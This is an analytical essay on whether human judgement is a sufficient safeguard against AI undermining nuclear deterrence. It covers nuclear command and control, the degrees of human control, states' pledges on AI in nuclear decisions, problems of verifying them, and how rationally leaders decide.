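# Whether human judgement is the decisive safeguard against AI undermining nuclear deterrence

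## Nuclear deterrence and the case for relying on human judgement

Nuclear deterrence means preventing an attack by making the attacker expect nuclear retaliation whose harm would outweigh any gain from the attack. Nine states have nuclear weapons, and most give deterrence as their main reason for keeping them. Governments have relied partly on computers for nuclear warning and command since the early Cold War, so how much to leave to machines is an old question. Artificial intelligence (AI) has reopened it, and many officials and scholars answer that AI will not overturn deterrence as long as people, not machines, decide whether to use nuclear weapons.

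AI in this debate mostly means machine learning, in which a program derives its rules from data instead of following instructions written by a programmer. Lin (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, points out that people generally cannot read those rules in the finished system, so they struggle to explain why it reached a given conclusion. Lin also notes that because machine learning is a way of programming computers, nuclear forces could in principle use it wherever they already use computers, which is nearly everywhere.

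### What deterrence requires

The basic reasoning is a comparison. Suppose an attacker hopes to gain G, believes with probability p that the victim will retaliate, and would lose C if that happened. The attack looks unattractive whenever

p × C > G.

If an attacker would lose a hundred times as much from retaliation as it hopes to gain, the threat deters it unless it puts the chance of retaliation below 1 per cent. A threat can therefore deter even when nobody fully believes it. This is a simplification, because leaders do not multiply such numbers, and scholars disagree about how far leaders weigh losses against gains at all.

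The p in the formula is credibility, meaning how likely the target of a threat thinks it is that the other side will carry it out. An American threat to retaliate for a nuclear attack on American cities is easy to believe, but a threat to retaliate for an attack on an ally is less so, because carrying it out would invite strikes on those same cities. France built its own arsenal partly because it doubted that the United States would take that risk. Credibility also depends on whether a launch order would be carried out. Dumbacher, in *Who Can Start Nuclear War*, says American deterrence depends on the expectation that the armed forces would retaliate as soon as the president gives a legal order. An adversary who thought the order might never reach the crews would have reason to doubt the threat, however resolute the president seemed.

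How much an attacker stands to lose depends on the other side's second-strike capability, meaning nuclear forces that can survive a first strike and retaliate. The standard example is the missile submarine, because an attacker who destroys every airfield and silo still faces the missiles of a submarine it cannot find. The number of warheads likely to survive therefore matters more than the total. Singer (2026), in *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might*, points out that China has maintained deterrence against the United States with about 600 warheads, roughly 16 per cent of the American 3,700. That works only if the United States expects enough of the 600 to survive a counterforce strike, an attack aimed at destroying an enemy's nuclear forces before the enemy can use them.

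Strategic stability means that no nuclear-armed state sees an advantage in striking first, even in a crisis. If two states keep all their missiles in a few silos, and each can destroy the other's silos in one blow, whoever fires first disarms the other. Each therefore has a reason to fire on a rumour of attack, and knows that the other does too. If both move their missiles to submarines that the other cannot find, that reason disappears, even though the number of warheads has not changed. The inequality above leaves out this danger because it compares attacking with continued peace, whereas a state that expects an enemy strike compares attacking now with being struck first.

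### From sensor to launch

A threat of retaliation needs an organisation that can carry it out. Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) comprises the sensors, links, procedures and people through which a state detects nuclear use, decides on it and orders it. More is publicly known about the American arrangements than about any others. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) mentions an estimate of 250 separate systems on the ground, in the air and in space. The Pentagon assigns them the jobs of ensuring that authorised nuclear operations go ahead and preventing accidental, inadvertent or unauthorised use. These jobs conflict, since sending an order faster usually leaves less time for someone to notice that it is based on a mistake.

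Knight-Boyle (2025), in *All the King's Weapons*, describes how the United States would detect and confirm an incoming attack. Satellites with infrared sensors detect the heat of a large missile's engines almost at once. Ground stations pass the data to the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), to Strategic Command (STRATCOM), which is responsible for the country's nuclear forces, and to the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon. Crews at NORAD and STRATCOM then tell their commanders how confident they are that an attack is under way. About ten minutes after launch, ground radars at five sites from Greenland to California could confirm the missiles in mid-flight. American planners want this confirmation because radar and infrared sensors rely on different physics, so a single fault is unlikely to cause false readings in both.

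Meanwhile, a conference call expands from duty officers to cabinet members, though in a massive surprise attack the officer in charge would probably bring in the president immediately. The commander of STRATCOM would set out the options, and the president can pick one from a book of pre-planned strikes, ask for something else, or wait for the incoming missiles to land. To order a strike, the president proves his identity with a code from a card. The command center turns the order into an encrypted message of about 150 characters, which it could send within a minute. Land-based missiles could launch as little as two minutes after their crews receive the message, submarine missiles would be ready after about fifteen, and no missile can be recalled after launch.

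An intercontinental missile needs roughly 30 minutes to fly between Russia and the United States, and a missile from a submarine near the coast needs perhaps half that or less. If the radars take ten minutes of a 30-minute flight, and sending and executing the order takes three, 17 minutes remain. Briefing the president, finding advisers and moving the president to a secure place would presumably use up much of that. The experts Knight-Boyle relies on estimate that the president would have less than ten minutes to consider and decide, and Ronald Reagan wrote in his memoirs of six. Singer's estimate is roughly 15 to 30 minutes, but it includes verifying the attack as well as weighing a response.

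Time pressure matters most to a state that plans to launch on warning, which means retaliating on signs of an incoming attack, before any warhead has landed. A president willing to retaliate from submarines can wait to see whether warheads land. Missiles in fixed silos are more vulnerable, and an attack would probably destroy any that had not been launched. Lin concludes that any assessment of AI in nuclear command must consider the forces under command, because a state without vulnerable silo missiles would not need to launch them on warning, so a false alarm would be less dangerous to it.

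A president could also start the process without an alarm, for instance in the middle of a conventional war. Robert Kehler, a former commander of STRATCOM, told Knight-Boyle that the steps would be very similar but without the time pressure, so officers could ask the president why he wanted to use nuclear weapons and bring in his advisers. Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, likewise contrasts the few minutes of a launch on warning with crises in which leaders would have days or weeks to deliberate. Much of the worry about AI and haste concerns decisions that follow an alarm, but when leaders have days or weeks, the quality of the intelligence and advice matters more.

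Only the American president can order the country's use of nuclear weapons, and he can do so without anyone's consent. Officers must refuse an illegal order, but a few refusals would not stop a launch, because two of the five crews that control a squadron of 50 land-based missiles are enough to fire them. Singer writes that in China only the chairman of the Central Military Commission, who is also the general secretary of the Communist Party, has this authority. The president has it in Russia and France, and the prime minister has it in Britain. In India and Pakistan, a council under the prime minister decides. Lin finds no known arrangement in which anyone but the national leader or leaders makes the decision.

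Many people therefore exercise judgement along the chain, though very few have authority over its outcome. Warning crews, intelligence analysts and planners largely determine what the leader sees and which options he can choose from. AI has begun to enter their work much more than the leader's.

### Where AI enters the chain

American early-warning systems are already semi-automated. Software detects and tracks possible launches, and operators interpret the results (Agahi, 2026, *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*). To reduce false tracks, the defence company Northrop Grumman was developing machine-learning software for the US Space Force in 2024 that uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to estimate whether it is a missile. Agahi also lists proposals for software that would compare the infrared signature of a suspected launch with those of known missiles, or check sensor readings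 for signs of a malfunction. Technical failures have caused several nuclear false alarms, so these tools address a real weakness. They would help operators more with judging whether a missile is in the air than with judging why someone launched it, which can matter just as much.

Intelligence fusion combines satellite, radar and other data into a single picture. The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the armed forces, has announced plans for such software to find connections human analysts might miss. In *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine*, The New Republic infers from contracts, government documents and commanders' statements that AI is entering the systems that predict when an enemy is about to fire and identify what to disable beforehand. If that is right, AI would be shaping decisions about pre-emption, well before any conference about retaliation.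 However, the inference rests on scattered documents, and no government has confirmed it as a whole.

Planning is another candidate. Lin mentions software that plans the best flight path for a cruise missile before a conflict, and software that proposes courses of action to commanders during one. He considers the peacetime task much safer because people have time to check the result and a clear standard to check it against. Peters (2026), in *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons*, wants people to keep the launch decision but urges the Pentagon to use large language models, AI systems that work with text, to understand how a crisis might escalate. STRATCOM may also want planning software. Kehler told Knight-Boyle that the command has tried for decades to build new strike options faster in a crisis. Planning software is an obvious way to do that.

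Communications security has attracted the least controversy. In Breaking Defense's *AI has role to play in protecting American nuclear C2 systems*, a head of STRATCOM argued for using AI to defend command networks, with a human still involved. Paul Scharre and Michael Depp, who study military technology, told War on the Rocks in 2026 that the Pentagon was making progress in using AI for NC3 cybersecurity. Outside the chain itself, Lin sees room for AI to predict which missile parts will fail and to vet people with access to the weapons.

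It is hard to establish how far this has gone. Lin wrote in 2025 that the public does not know specifically how any state uses AI in nuclear command. Shanahan, a retired US Air Force general, saw no evidence in September 2025 that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into NC3 or its formal decision procedures, though he thought AI was almost certain to enter neighbouring systems. In mid-2026, Scharre and Depp still described nuclear operations as "taking a back seat" at the Pentagon to AI for planning, intelligence analysis and office work.

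There have been signs of movement since then. Salem reports in *STRATCOM* that the command's current head, Admiral Richard Correll, told its annual symposium that the Pentagon is modernising NC3 and integrating AI at the same time, which need not mean integrating AI into NC3. Defense Daily's *STRATCOM Wants Innovation Alliance To Advance NC3 Technologies* reports that STRATCOM has also invited companies and universities to join an alliance for new NC3 technology. On China, Singer cites an analysis of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals published by the Chinese military, none of which concerned nuclear decisions. This is some evidence that China is not pursuing such uses, but a military is unlikely to advertise its most secret programme in an open tender. Most likely, as of 2026, militaries use AI in conventional intelligence and planning, which also inform nuclear decisions,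 and developers are adapting it for warning and network defence. There is no public evidence that AI is used in the launch decision, and Lin knows of no serious proposal to use it there.

### The argument in four premises

If AI stays out of the launch decision, why would that keep deterrence safe? The argument needs four premises, and people who rely on it seldom set out all of them:

1. People will keep the decision on nuclear use.
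2. They will judge for themselves and not ratify machine output.
3. Their judgement will be rational or cautious enough.
4. Every way in which AI could upset deterrence passes through that decision.

There is a strong case for expecting people to keep the decision to use nuclear weapons, and Singer makes it most fully. An AI fit to make that decision would have to withstand opponents' attempts to manipulate its inputs, which engineers have found very hard to achieve, and it would have no nuclear wars to learn from. The political obstacles are even greater. Elected leaders would face an outcry if they proposed to hand over the most important decision of their lives, and authoritarian rulers are even less inclined to share power with anyone or anything. Several nuclear-armed states have also pledged to keep humans in control. The main reason for doubt is that a government may fear its own destruction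 more than a machine's error, as the Soviet Union did when it built Perimeter, a system to secure retaliation after the death of its leaders.

Leaving the decision to a human does not guarantee independent judgement. Lin imagines a fully automated chain that takes in satellite and radar data and gives the national leader a confident recommendation. There is a human in the loop, since nothing happens until a person approves, but that person has only the information the system supplied. Singer answers that political leaders are too sure of themselves to follow a machine against their own judgement. He may well be right, but a leader cannot judge whether missiles are in the air without first learning from a person or software what the sensors show. Shanahan adds that decision-makers may not even know that AI has shaped the information they receive.

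Trust in human judgement comes largely from history. The best-known example is Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 judged a satellite warning to be a malfunction. *AI In The Line Of Fire* cites three false alarms, from 1979, 1983 and 1995, as proof of an "irreplaceable role of human judgment". The Irregular Warfare Center describes this as the consistent lesson of four decades of arms control scholarship, and argues that current military AI is moving against it. Good judgement is harder to define than these accounts suggest. Deterrence needs leaders who are slow to believe an alarm, but it also needs adversaries to expect those leaders to retaliate against a real attack. A leader known to be too cautious ever to fire would not launch on a false alarm, but would also have no credible threat. Rational judgement and cautious judgement can therefore lead to different decisions, and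 the premise does not settle which of them deterrence depends on.

The last premise concerns how much a rule about who decides can cover. American doctrine, in Shanahan's summary, divides nuclear command into five functions: managing the forces, planning, monitoring the situation, deciding, and directing the forces. Such a rule covers only deciding, and it does not govern the adversary's technology. If AI enabled one state to track another's missile submarines, the incentive to strike first could grow while both leaders still made every decision themselves. Singer is confident that leaders will neither hand over the decision nor defer to a machine, but he still argues that AI is making humans more likely to start a nuclear war, through arms racing, miscalculation and weapons that leave less time to respond.

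His position is consistent because "human judgement protects deterrence" can mean either that human judgement is necessary, so deterrence would be unsafe without it, or that it is sufficient, so AI cannot overturn deterrence while it is in place. Lin, Shanahan and Peters all hold the first claim in some form, as do the governments that have made pledges. Specialists rarely assert the second outright. It is mostly implied, when someone raises AI and nuclear risk in general and is told that a human will stay in the loop. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI, 2025) reports a concern among its own science advisers that keeping a human in the loop may be "necessary but insufficient", because AI and other technologies can undermine the information people use to decide.

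The claim that human judgement is sufficient requires all four premises, so it fails if any one of them clearly fails. Even a hundred officers who saw through false alarms would not establish it, because deterrence can break down in other ways. The claim that human judgement is necessary is harder to refute, because a critic would have to show that deterrence could be at least as safe with the decision automated. Examples of leaders who panicked or misread a warning do not show this, since a machine in their place might have done worse.

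## What counts as human control over nuclear weapons

Whether people will keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons depends partly on what counts as control. Governments have promised "human control", "human involvement" and a "human in the loop", often as if these meant the same thing. Su, Wan and colleagues (2025) reviewed official positions for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute in *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* and found that states share no definition of the main terms. Two governments can therefore make the same promise and build quite different systems.

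### Degrees of control

A system with a human in the loop cannot act until a person approves. With a human on the loop, it acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With a human out of the loop, nobody can stop it in time. In-the-loop and on-the-loop systems differ most when the person does nothing, perhaps because they are dead, confused or cut off, since the first then stays idle and the second goes ahead.

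Nobody can recall a nuclear missile after launch, so a supervisor on the loop could only stop a strike before the missile left its silo. Suppose software starts a ten-minute countdown to launch when it detects an attack. If a broken telephone line keeps the supervisor from cancelling in that time, the missile launches just as it would if the supervisor had consented.

The phrase "human in the loop" does not distinguish between formal authority, where a person must approve, and informed judgement, where that person could reasonably refuse. A person can reasonably refuse only if they have some way of noticing that a recommendation is wrong and enough time to act on it. Meaningful human control is a stricter standard than approval alone, because it requires that the person has the information, time, understanding and authority to decide otherwise.

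Let a be the probability that a person approves a launch recommendation when the attack is real, and b the probability that they approve it when the alarm is false. Formal authority requires only that nothing happens without approval, whatever a and b are. Informed judgement requires b to be well below a. An officer who approves 99 per cent of recommendations in both cases has complete formal authority but adds almost no protection. One who refuses half of them at random would halve the number of mistaken launches, but would also halve the chance of retaliation against a real attack, weakening the threat that deterrence relies on. Nobody knows a or b for a real nuclear decision, but the comparison suggests judging any arrangement by whether the person would see anything different if the machine were mistaken.

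### An idea borrowed from autonomous weapons

Most of the diplomatic work on human control concerned lethal autonomous weapon systems, which can select and attack targets without further human action. States have discussed them since 2014, mainly under a 1980 treaty on especially harmful conventional weapons. The International Committee of the Red Cross proposed that people keep significant control over two critical functions, selecting targets and attacking them. According to a 2024 UN report, which Su and colleagues summarise, states thought an operator should know enough about the weapon and its surroundings to comply with international law. They also thought the operator should be able to limit the kinds of target and the duration, area and scale of an attack, change the mission, and interrupt the system or switch it off.

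Even in that debate, governments disagreed about the basic terms. Russia rejects any notion of "meaningful" control, and Britain holds that the right degree of involvement varies with the weapon and the circumstances. The United States largely avoids the word "control" and requires that commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". For conventional weapons it also avoids the phrase "in the loop", which it uses for nuclear ones. One argument for avoiding the phrase is that it misleadingly suggests someone steers a weapon all the way from launch to impact, which is seldom possible.

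The idea transfers badly to nuclear weapons for several reasons. The most obvious is that it addresses a problem nuclear forces mostly do not have. A drone with target-recognition software may choose what to hit, but a nuclear missile flies to coordinates that planners chose. In the United States, they do so after STRATCOM and the regional commands have nominated and vetted the targets. A rule against machines selecting and attacking targets would therefore leave nuclear command almost unchanged, because AI is entering it through warning, intelligence and planning. Humans also lose the power to interrupt an attack, one of the most useful items on the UN list, once a missile is launched.

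The standard for adequate control is also different. An operator of an autonomous weapon needs enough information to obey the law, for instance to tell soldiers from civilians. A national leader needs to know whether an attack is under way, who started it and whether there is anything to gain by responding now. Someone could satisfy every item on the UN list and still be deceived about whether a war had begun. It is also fairly easy to identify a drone's operator and ask what they knew, whereas nuclear decisions pass through a long chain of people, and the person with the authority is usually the furthest from the sensors.

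### Three hard cases

Suppose that software compares thousands of possible responses to an attack and shows the president only the one it ranks highest. The president can approve or reject it, and so keeps full formal authority, but the room for judgement depends on which options remain after a rejection. If the software dropped the option of waiting for the missiles to land because it scored badly, the president would have to think of it unaided, within minutes. Daryl Kimball, who directs the Arms Control Association, an American research and advocacy group, warns in the association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026) that commanders under pressure may be shown a similarly narrowed set of options that leaves out more creative solutions. A president who could see the discarded options, and could consult an adviser who had not relied on the software, would be much better placed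 to refuse.

People also narrow a leader's choices. An American president picks from a book of strikes that others wrote, but the defence secretary has to approve those plans and they have to conform to international law, so officials have had time to object. Software that devised and ranked a new option during a crisis would skip most of that review. A leader offered only the software's top-ranked option would therefore count as a human in the loop but, without further safeguards, would not be exercising informed judgement.

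An officer who relays an authenticated order is literally a human in the loop, because the missile cannot launch until the officer acts. The officer's job is to check that the order is genuine and legal. They may exercise real judgement about whether it is genuine, and could catch a forged message, but they exercise none about whether to use nuclear weapons, because they have neither the information nor the authority to question whether the order is wise.

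Few governments would want to change that, because crews who each judged the crisis for themselves would make retaliation less certain and take control of the forces away from civilian leaders. Meaningful control is therefore a sensible goal only at the posts where someone makes the decision or establishes the facts, and a more limited check will do elsewhere. The example of the relaying officer also shows that having a "human in the loop" guarantees little. A state could truthfully claim to have humans in the loop even if they did nothing but confirm codes in an otherwise automated chain.

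The warning centre is the most difficult of the three. Suppose that software removes birds, debris and sensor noise from the data before operators see it. The operators decide whether to report an attack, so they have formal authority over the warning. If the software misclassifies a satellite launch as a missile, the track appears on the screen and they can question it, but if it deletes a real missile as noise, they see nothing to question. Their control therefore covers only false alarms. An engineer who retunes the filter to reduce false alarms also makes missed attacks more likely, even though no one in the room has decided to accept that risk.

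The operators could judge for themselves if they had the unfiltered data or a second sensor whose readings did not pass through the same software. The United States currently has such a check because it confirms infrared detections by radar. This check would weaken if a single model processed both streams, since one fault could then corrupt both. Whether this centre is under human control depends on how the data reaches the people in it, so counting them cannot settle the question.

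### What governments have promised

The most detailed American commitment is in the Biden administration's 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, which promised that the United States would always keep a human in the loop for any action "critical to informing and executing decisions by the President" about starting or ending nuclear use. This wording covers warning and intelligence ("informing") as well as the work of launch crews ("executing"). The review is policy, not law, so a later administration can replace it.

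In the same year, France, Britain and the United States submitted a working paper to the review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. They promised to maintain human control and involvement for actions "critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions concerning nuclear weapons employment". Two more nuclear-armed states had now made nearly the same commitment, again without listing the critical actions.

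China's commitment is narrower because it omits "informing" and "executing" and covers only the decision itself. In Lima in November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" (quoted in Saltini and Pan, 2024, *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*). The statement mattered politically because China had joined the United States in a pledge specifically about nuclear weapons.

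Congress then wrote a version into American law. Section 1638 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2025 makes it national policy that AI should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards. These include the validation of messages from command authorities and the principle of requiring "positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President". This protects the last step, when people carry out an order, but does not mention the information on which the president bases that order.

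The broadest text is UN General Assembly resolution 80/23, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025). In it, the Assembly demanded that "human control and oversight is maintained" over nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) systems until nuclear weapons are eliminated. The resolution, adopted on 1 December 2025, does not bind states. According to a United Nations record, the vote was 118 to 9 with 44 abstentions, and the nine included the United States, Russia, France, Britain, Israel and North Korea. Mennesson and Harjani (2026), in *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus*, note that no nuclear weapon state voted for it, so China must have abstained.

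The three states that submitted the 2022 working paper voted against the resolution, although they had already endorsed human control in the paper. The resolution goes further than the paper because it covers whole systems, not just critical actions, and ties the demand for human control to disarmament. The United States also objected on more general grounds. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* links the vote to Washington's complaint that a companion resolution on military AI could lead to a "global governance regime" for the technology.

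Some states without nuclear weapons dislike the pledge for a different reason. Su and colleagues report that officials from these states feared a sentence on human control of nuclear weapons might legitimise nuclear use as long as a human ordered it. After the officials questioned the sentence, the United States left it out when seeking support in 2023 for a political declaration on responsible military AI.

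The texts differ considerably when applied to the three hard cases:

| Text | Leader shown one machine-ranked option | Officer relaying an order | AI-filtered warning centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| US posture review and France–UK–US paper, 2022 | A person must be involved, but need not see alternatives | Covered by "executing" | Covered by "informing", if filtering counts as critical |
| Biden–Xi statement, 2024 | Satisfied once the leader approves | Not covered | Not covered |
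| Section 1638, fiscal 2025 | Not mentioned | Covered | Not mentioned |
| UN resolution 80/23, 2025 | Covered in general terms | Covered in general terms | Covered in general terms |

None of them requires that the person be able to refuse for good reason. They mostly secure formal authority, and those that reach furthest up the chain don't define their key terms.

### The states that have not made the pledge

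Russia, India, Israel and North Korea had expressed no clear official position on AI in nuclear weapons by October 2025, according to Su and colleagues. Russia came closest in a December 2024 interview with Sergei Karakaev, who commands its land-based nuclear missiles. He said it was "currently impractical" to replace a human in the decision to use nuclear weapons, because his forces had not fully studied even the AI they were introducing for routine work. This judgement is about the technology's maturity, so it could change as the technology improves. Russia has also argued that it is too early to discuss AI governance frameworks, and it voted against the UN resolution.

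Indian official documents say little about AI and nuclear weapons, though retired officers and analysts have argued against letting AI launch them. Under India's published command structure, only a political council can authorise nuclear use, which implies a human decision but does not commit India to one. Pakistan has gone slightly further by endorsing the Blueprint for Action from the REAIM summits, a series of international conferences on responsible military AI. Su and colleagues treat this as an exception to Pakistan's general silence on AI in nuclear weapons. Neither country was among the nine that opposed the UN resolution.

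Israel and North Korea both voted against it. Israel does not acknowledge having nuclear weapons, so it could hardly make a public pledge about who would launch them. North Korea has made no comparable pledge. The "international consensus" on human control that Kimball and others describe rests on explicit nuclear pledges from only four of the nine nuclear-armed states, plus Pakistan's endorsement of a broader document. A state that has made no pledge has not necessarily automated anything, and Lin found no known arrangement in which anyone but national leaders decides.

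### Did the US–China dialogue renew the pledge?

In September 2026 Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI and open a channel for reporting AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which describe the purpose as exchanging views on "risks and benefits". Neither quoted passage mentions nuclear weapons. Xi said at the White House that AI development must remain "always under human control" (Khaleej Times, *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents*, 2026), but he was speaking about AI in general.

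Something more specific seemed possible before the leaders met again in Shenzhen in November. *China, Russia and the US Discuss Control over the Use of AI in Nuclear Arsenals* (Zerkalo.az) relayed a South China Morning Post report that officials from the three countries were discussing the role of AI in nuclear command. On 19 November, Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin issued a joint declaration repeating that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought" and promising a dialogue on nuclear risks. None of the clauses quoted in Croucher's clause-by-clause analysis, *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration* (2026), concerns AI. Putin said afterwards that nobody would be forced to comply with the declaration (*Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*, The Korea Times, 2026).

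The next day the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that AI makes. AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions", as quoted in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). As Bessent described it, the agreement presumably covers a nuclear launch, and it also covers conventional war, which the Lima statement did not. But it is weaker than the Lima statement in other respects, because humans can be "involved" in a decision without controlling it, and because the agreement appeared in no written statement from the talks, as VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports. In the Chinese account quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Xi called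 for AI to stay under human control but did not mention military decisions. Both governments' statements are compatible with the 2024 pledge, but there is no sign that the dialogue has formally reaffirmed it.

### What the pledges leave out, and why they are hard to verify

States disagree about which systems make up NC3, so they could also disagree in good faith about whether a pledge covers a particular AI tool. Su and colleagues note that Chinese usage refers mainly to the software of technical command systems, while the American definition ranges from monitoring the situation to directing the forces. An AI model that produces intelligence reports for the whole army might fall outside both definitions, even if its reports also reach the president. The pledges also do not restrict AI in conventional weapons that could strike nuclear forces or their radars. For those weapons, Washington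 applies its looser standard of "appropriate" judgement.

Verifying human control is even harder. Under New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic forces, which expired in February 2026, inspectors could count missiles and launchers, but human control offers nothing similar to count. An approval step may be a few lines of code that engineers could delete an hour after an inspection. To check it properly, inspectors would have to examine software and procedures that are among a state's most closely guarded secrets, because an enemy who understood them might learn how to block or forge an order.

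Even complete access to the code would establish only that humans have formal authority. Whether officers question the software depends on their training, their workload and their susceptibility to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite evidence against it. Saltini and Pan conclude that there is no simple way to verify commitments to human control. They also warn that an operator who distrusts the software too much can distort a decision by hesitating when speed is critical.

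Unverifiable pledges still have some value. They give officials a reason to reject a contractor's design and legislators a standard to ask about. If Singer is right that rulers dislike sharing power, most of them would probably keep the launch decision even without a pledge, and a pledge that matches a government's own interests needs less checking. Verification matters most when a pledge conflicts with those interests, as it may for a state that fears losing its leaders in a first strike. Such a state also has the strongest reason to conceal what it has built.

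### Making the pledges operational

The most direct proposal is to replace the general phrase with a list. Su and colleagues suggest that nuclear-armed states go through the functions of nuclear command one by one, identify which features of AI they find destabilising in each, and define what human oversight would mean there. The list could distinguish the warning centre from the launch crew, which current pledges treat alike or ignore. The obstacle is secrecy, because a detailed list would reveal where a state uses AI and where it depends on a few people. States could begin with a common list of functions that omits the equipment behind them, but compliance would then be harder to check.

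Kimball wants the major nuclear-armed states to make a formal commitment to effective human control, ideally a binding one. He also proposes technical talks on automated "firebreaks", which would block AI-enabled actions that lead towards nuclear escalation. Permissive action links are a precedent for building a rule into hardware, since they prevent anyone from arming many nuclear weapons without a code. A firebreak between planning software and the launch network would be comparatively simple to specify. It is much less clear how to build one against a misleading assessment, because false reports travel along the same channels as true ones.

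Other proposals concern testing and shutdown. Governments could set stricter safety standards for AI the closer it comes to nuclear decisions, much as the European Union's AI Act sets stricter rules for riskier civilian uses, and could require a means of switching a system off. Su and colleagues compare this with a commitment technology companies made in Seoul in 2024. A shutdown switch would help only a warning centre that could still work without the software, so operators would have to keep practising the old methods. An enemy might also try to provoke a shutdown just before attacking.

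In 2023, American legislators proposed a bill to bar the use of federal money to launch a nuclear weapon with an autonomous weapon system. It would have made formal human authority over a launch a legal requirement without addressing the quality of human judgement. Kimball's suggestion that states move away from plans for prompt retaliation addresses that quality more directly, although it is not a rule about AI. A leader who does not need to decide in ten minutes can ask for the unfiltered data or a second opinion. However, a state with vulnerable silos might lose some of its missiles while it waits.

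### A limit on the probability of accidental launch

Saltini and Pan argue that requiring a human in the loop prescribes a design, like telling a reactor builder which valves to install, and guarantees no particular level of safety. Regulators of American civil reactors moved towards specifying the results they required. By 1986 they had a benchmark that a large release of radioactive material should occur less than once in a million years of reactor operation, and they increasingly left operators to show how a design would meet it. Saltini and Pan propose that nuclear-armed states similarly agree that AI should not raise the risk of nuclear use, and then set a measurable limit, such as a probability of accidental launch below 1 in 10,000,000 per year.

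To check a system against the limit, analysts would draw an event tree. They start with an initiating event, such as software that reports missiles that do not exist, and estimate the chance that each successive safeguard fails. With invented figures, suppose the software does this once a year. Redundant systems miss the error 1 time in 100, operators miss it 1 time in 100, and a leader who receives the warning orders a launch 1 time in 100. The annual risk is then

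1 × 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.000001,

or 1 in a million, which is ten times the limit. The state would have to remove the software from that role or make some safeguard ten times better, and then repeat the exercise for every other initiating event, because the limit applies to the total.

The method works for any technology, allows for the possibility that a person adds little, and makes assumptions visible. For example, if the operators see only data that the faulty software has already processed, they may miss half the errors that the redundant systems miss, rather than 1 in 100. That change would make the result fifty times worse with the same number of humans in the loop.

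One objection is that nobody can supply the figures. Reactor engineers can test pumps until they fail, but there are no comparable data on leaders who face a false warning of nuclear attack. The historical record is also too short. If a state had gone 80 years without an accidental launch, that would show with 95 per cent confidence only that its annual risk was below about 4 per cent. Showing that the risk was below 1 in 10,000,000 would take some 30 million years without an accident. Saltini and Pan accept that these techniques deal poorly with human and organisational factors, and reactor regulators have kept some fixed requirements for this reason, including layers of independent safeguards. Those factors are most of what matters when a president has a few minutes to decide.

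"Accidental" would also be hard to define. A launch prompted by a false warning of incoming missiles clearly counts. It is less clear whether a leader's deliberate first strike counts if software had exaggerated an enemy's preparations, since nothing malfunctioned in the ordinary sense. A limit on mistaken launches also does not cover failure to retaliate against a real attack. A state could meet the limit by making its weapons nearly impossible to fire, but that would weaken its deterrent, so it would need a second target for reliability.

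A risk limit that fully replaced the human requirement would allow a state to remove people from the chain whenever its own analysts calculated that a machine made fewer mistakes. Rivals would find that calculation at least as hard to check as a pledge. Saltini and Pan avoid this problem by asking the United States and China to build on their commitment to human control, which seems the stronger form of the proposal. States would use the event tree to find weak safeguards and keep the human requirement while the numbers remain so uncertain. Saltini and Pan also concede that states may be unable to quantify the risk with confidence, or may decide that even 1 in 10,000,000 a year is too high. Nine states exactly at that limit would together run a risk of about 1 in 11,000 over a century.

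## Whether leaders decide rationally

A human decision protects deterrence only if the human decides well. People who rely on human judgement usually say that leaders are rational, but "rational" has at least three meanings, and a leader can be rational in one sense but not the others.

### Three meanings of rationality

In economics and much of deterrence theory, a rational person weights the value of each possible result of an option by how likely they think it is, and consistently chooses the option with the highest total. Such a person can still have false beliefs or monstrous aims. For example, a leader who attacks because they are convinced that the enemy's missiles no longer work is rational in this sense.

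Rationality can also mean holding accurate beliefs, or at least beliefs that fit the available evidence. In *Reckless States and Realism*, Mearsheimer (2009) defines a rational state as one that studies its surroundings and thinks intelligently about how to survive. He argues that such a state still miscalculates sometimes because rivals hide their strength and intentions. He distinguishes these errors from foolishness, which means ignoring relevant information or acting on irrelevant information. Misjudging an enemy therefore does not prove that a leader is irrational, though it can do just as much damage as irrationality.

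In everyday speech, a rational leader is often a prudent one, who refuses to run even a small risk of catastrophe. Prudence can stop a leader from acting on a bad estimate of the risk, but consistent reasoning cannot. Suppose the loss from retaliation would be 100 times the gain from an attack, and the true chance of retaliation is 60 per cent. A consistent leader who knows this does not attack, because the expected loss is 60 times the gain. If the leader wrongly puts the chance at 0.5 per cent, the expected loss is only half the gain, and the same reasoning favours an attack. A prudent leader with the same false belief might still hold back, because a 1 in 200 chance of losing the country is too high.

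What deterrence requires of leaders also depends on the position they are in:

| The leader is | Deterrence needs | It can do without |
|---|---|---|
| Considering an attack | Enough fear of retaliation, and a belief that it is likely enough | Exact calculation |
| Threatening to retaliate | A rival who expects the leader to do it | A threat that would be sensible to carry out |
| Facing a warning of attack | An accurate belief about whether the attack is real, or the prudence to wait | A quick decision, if the forces can survive an attack |

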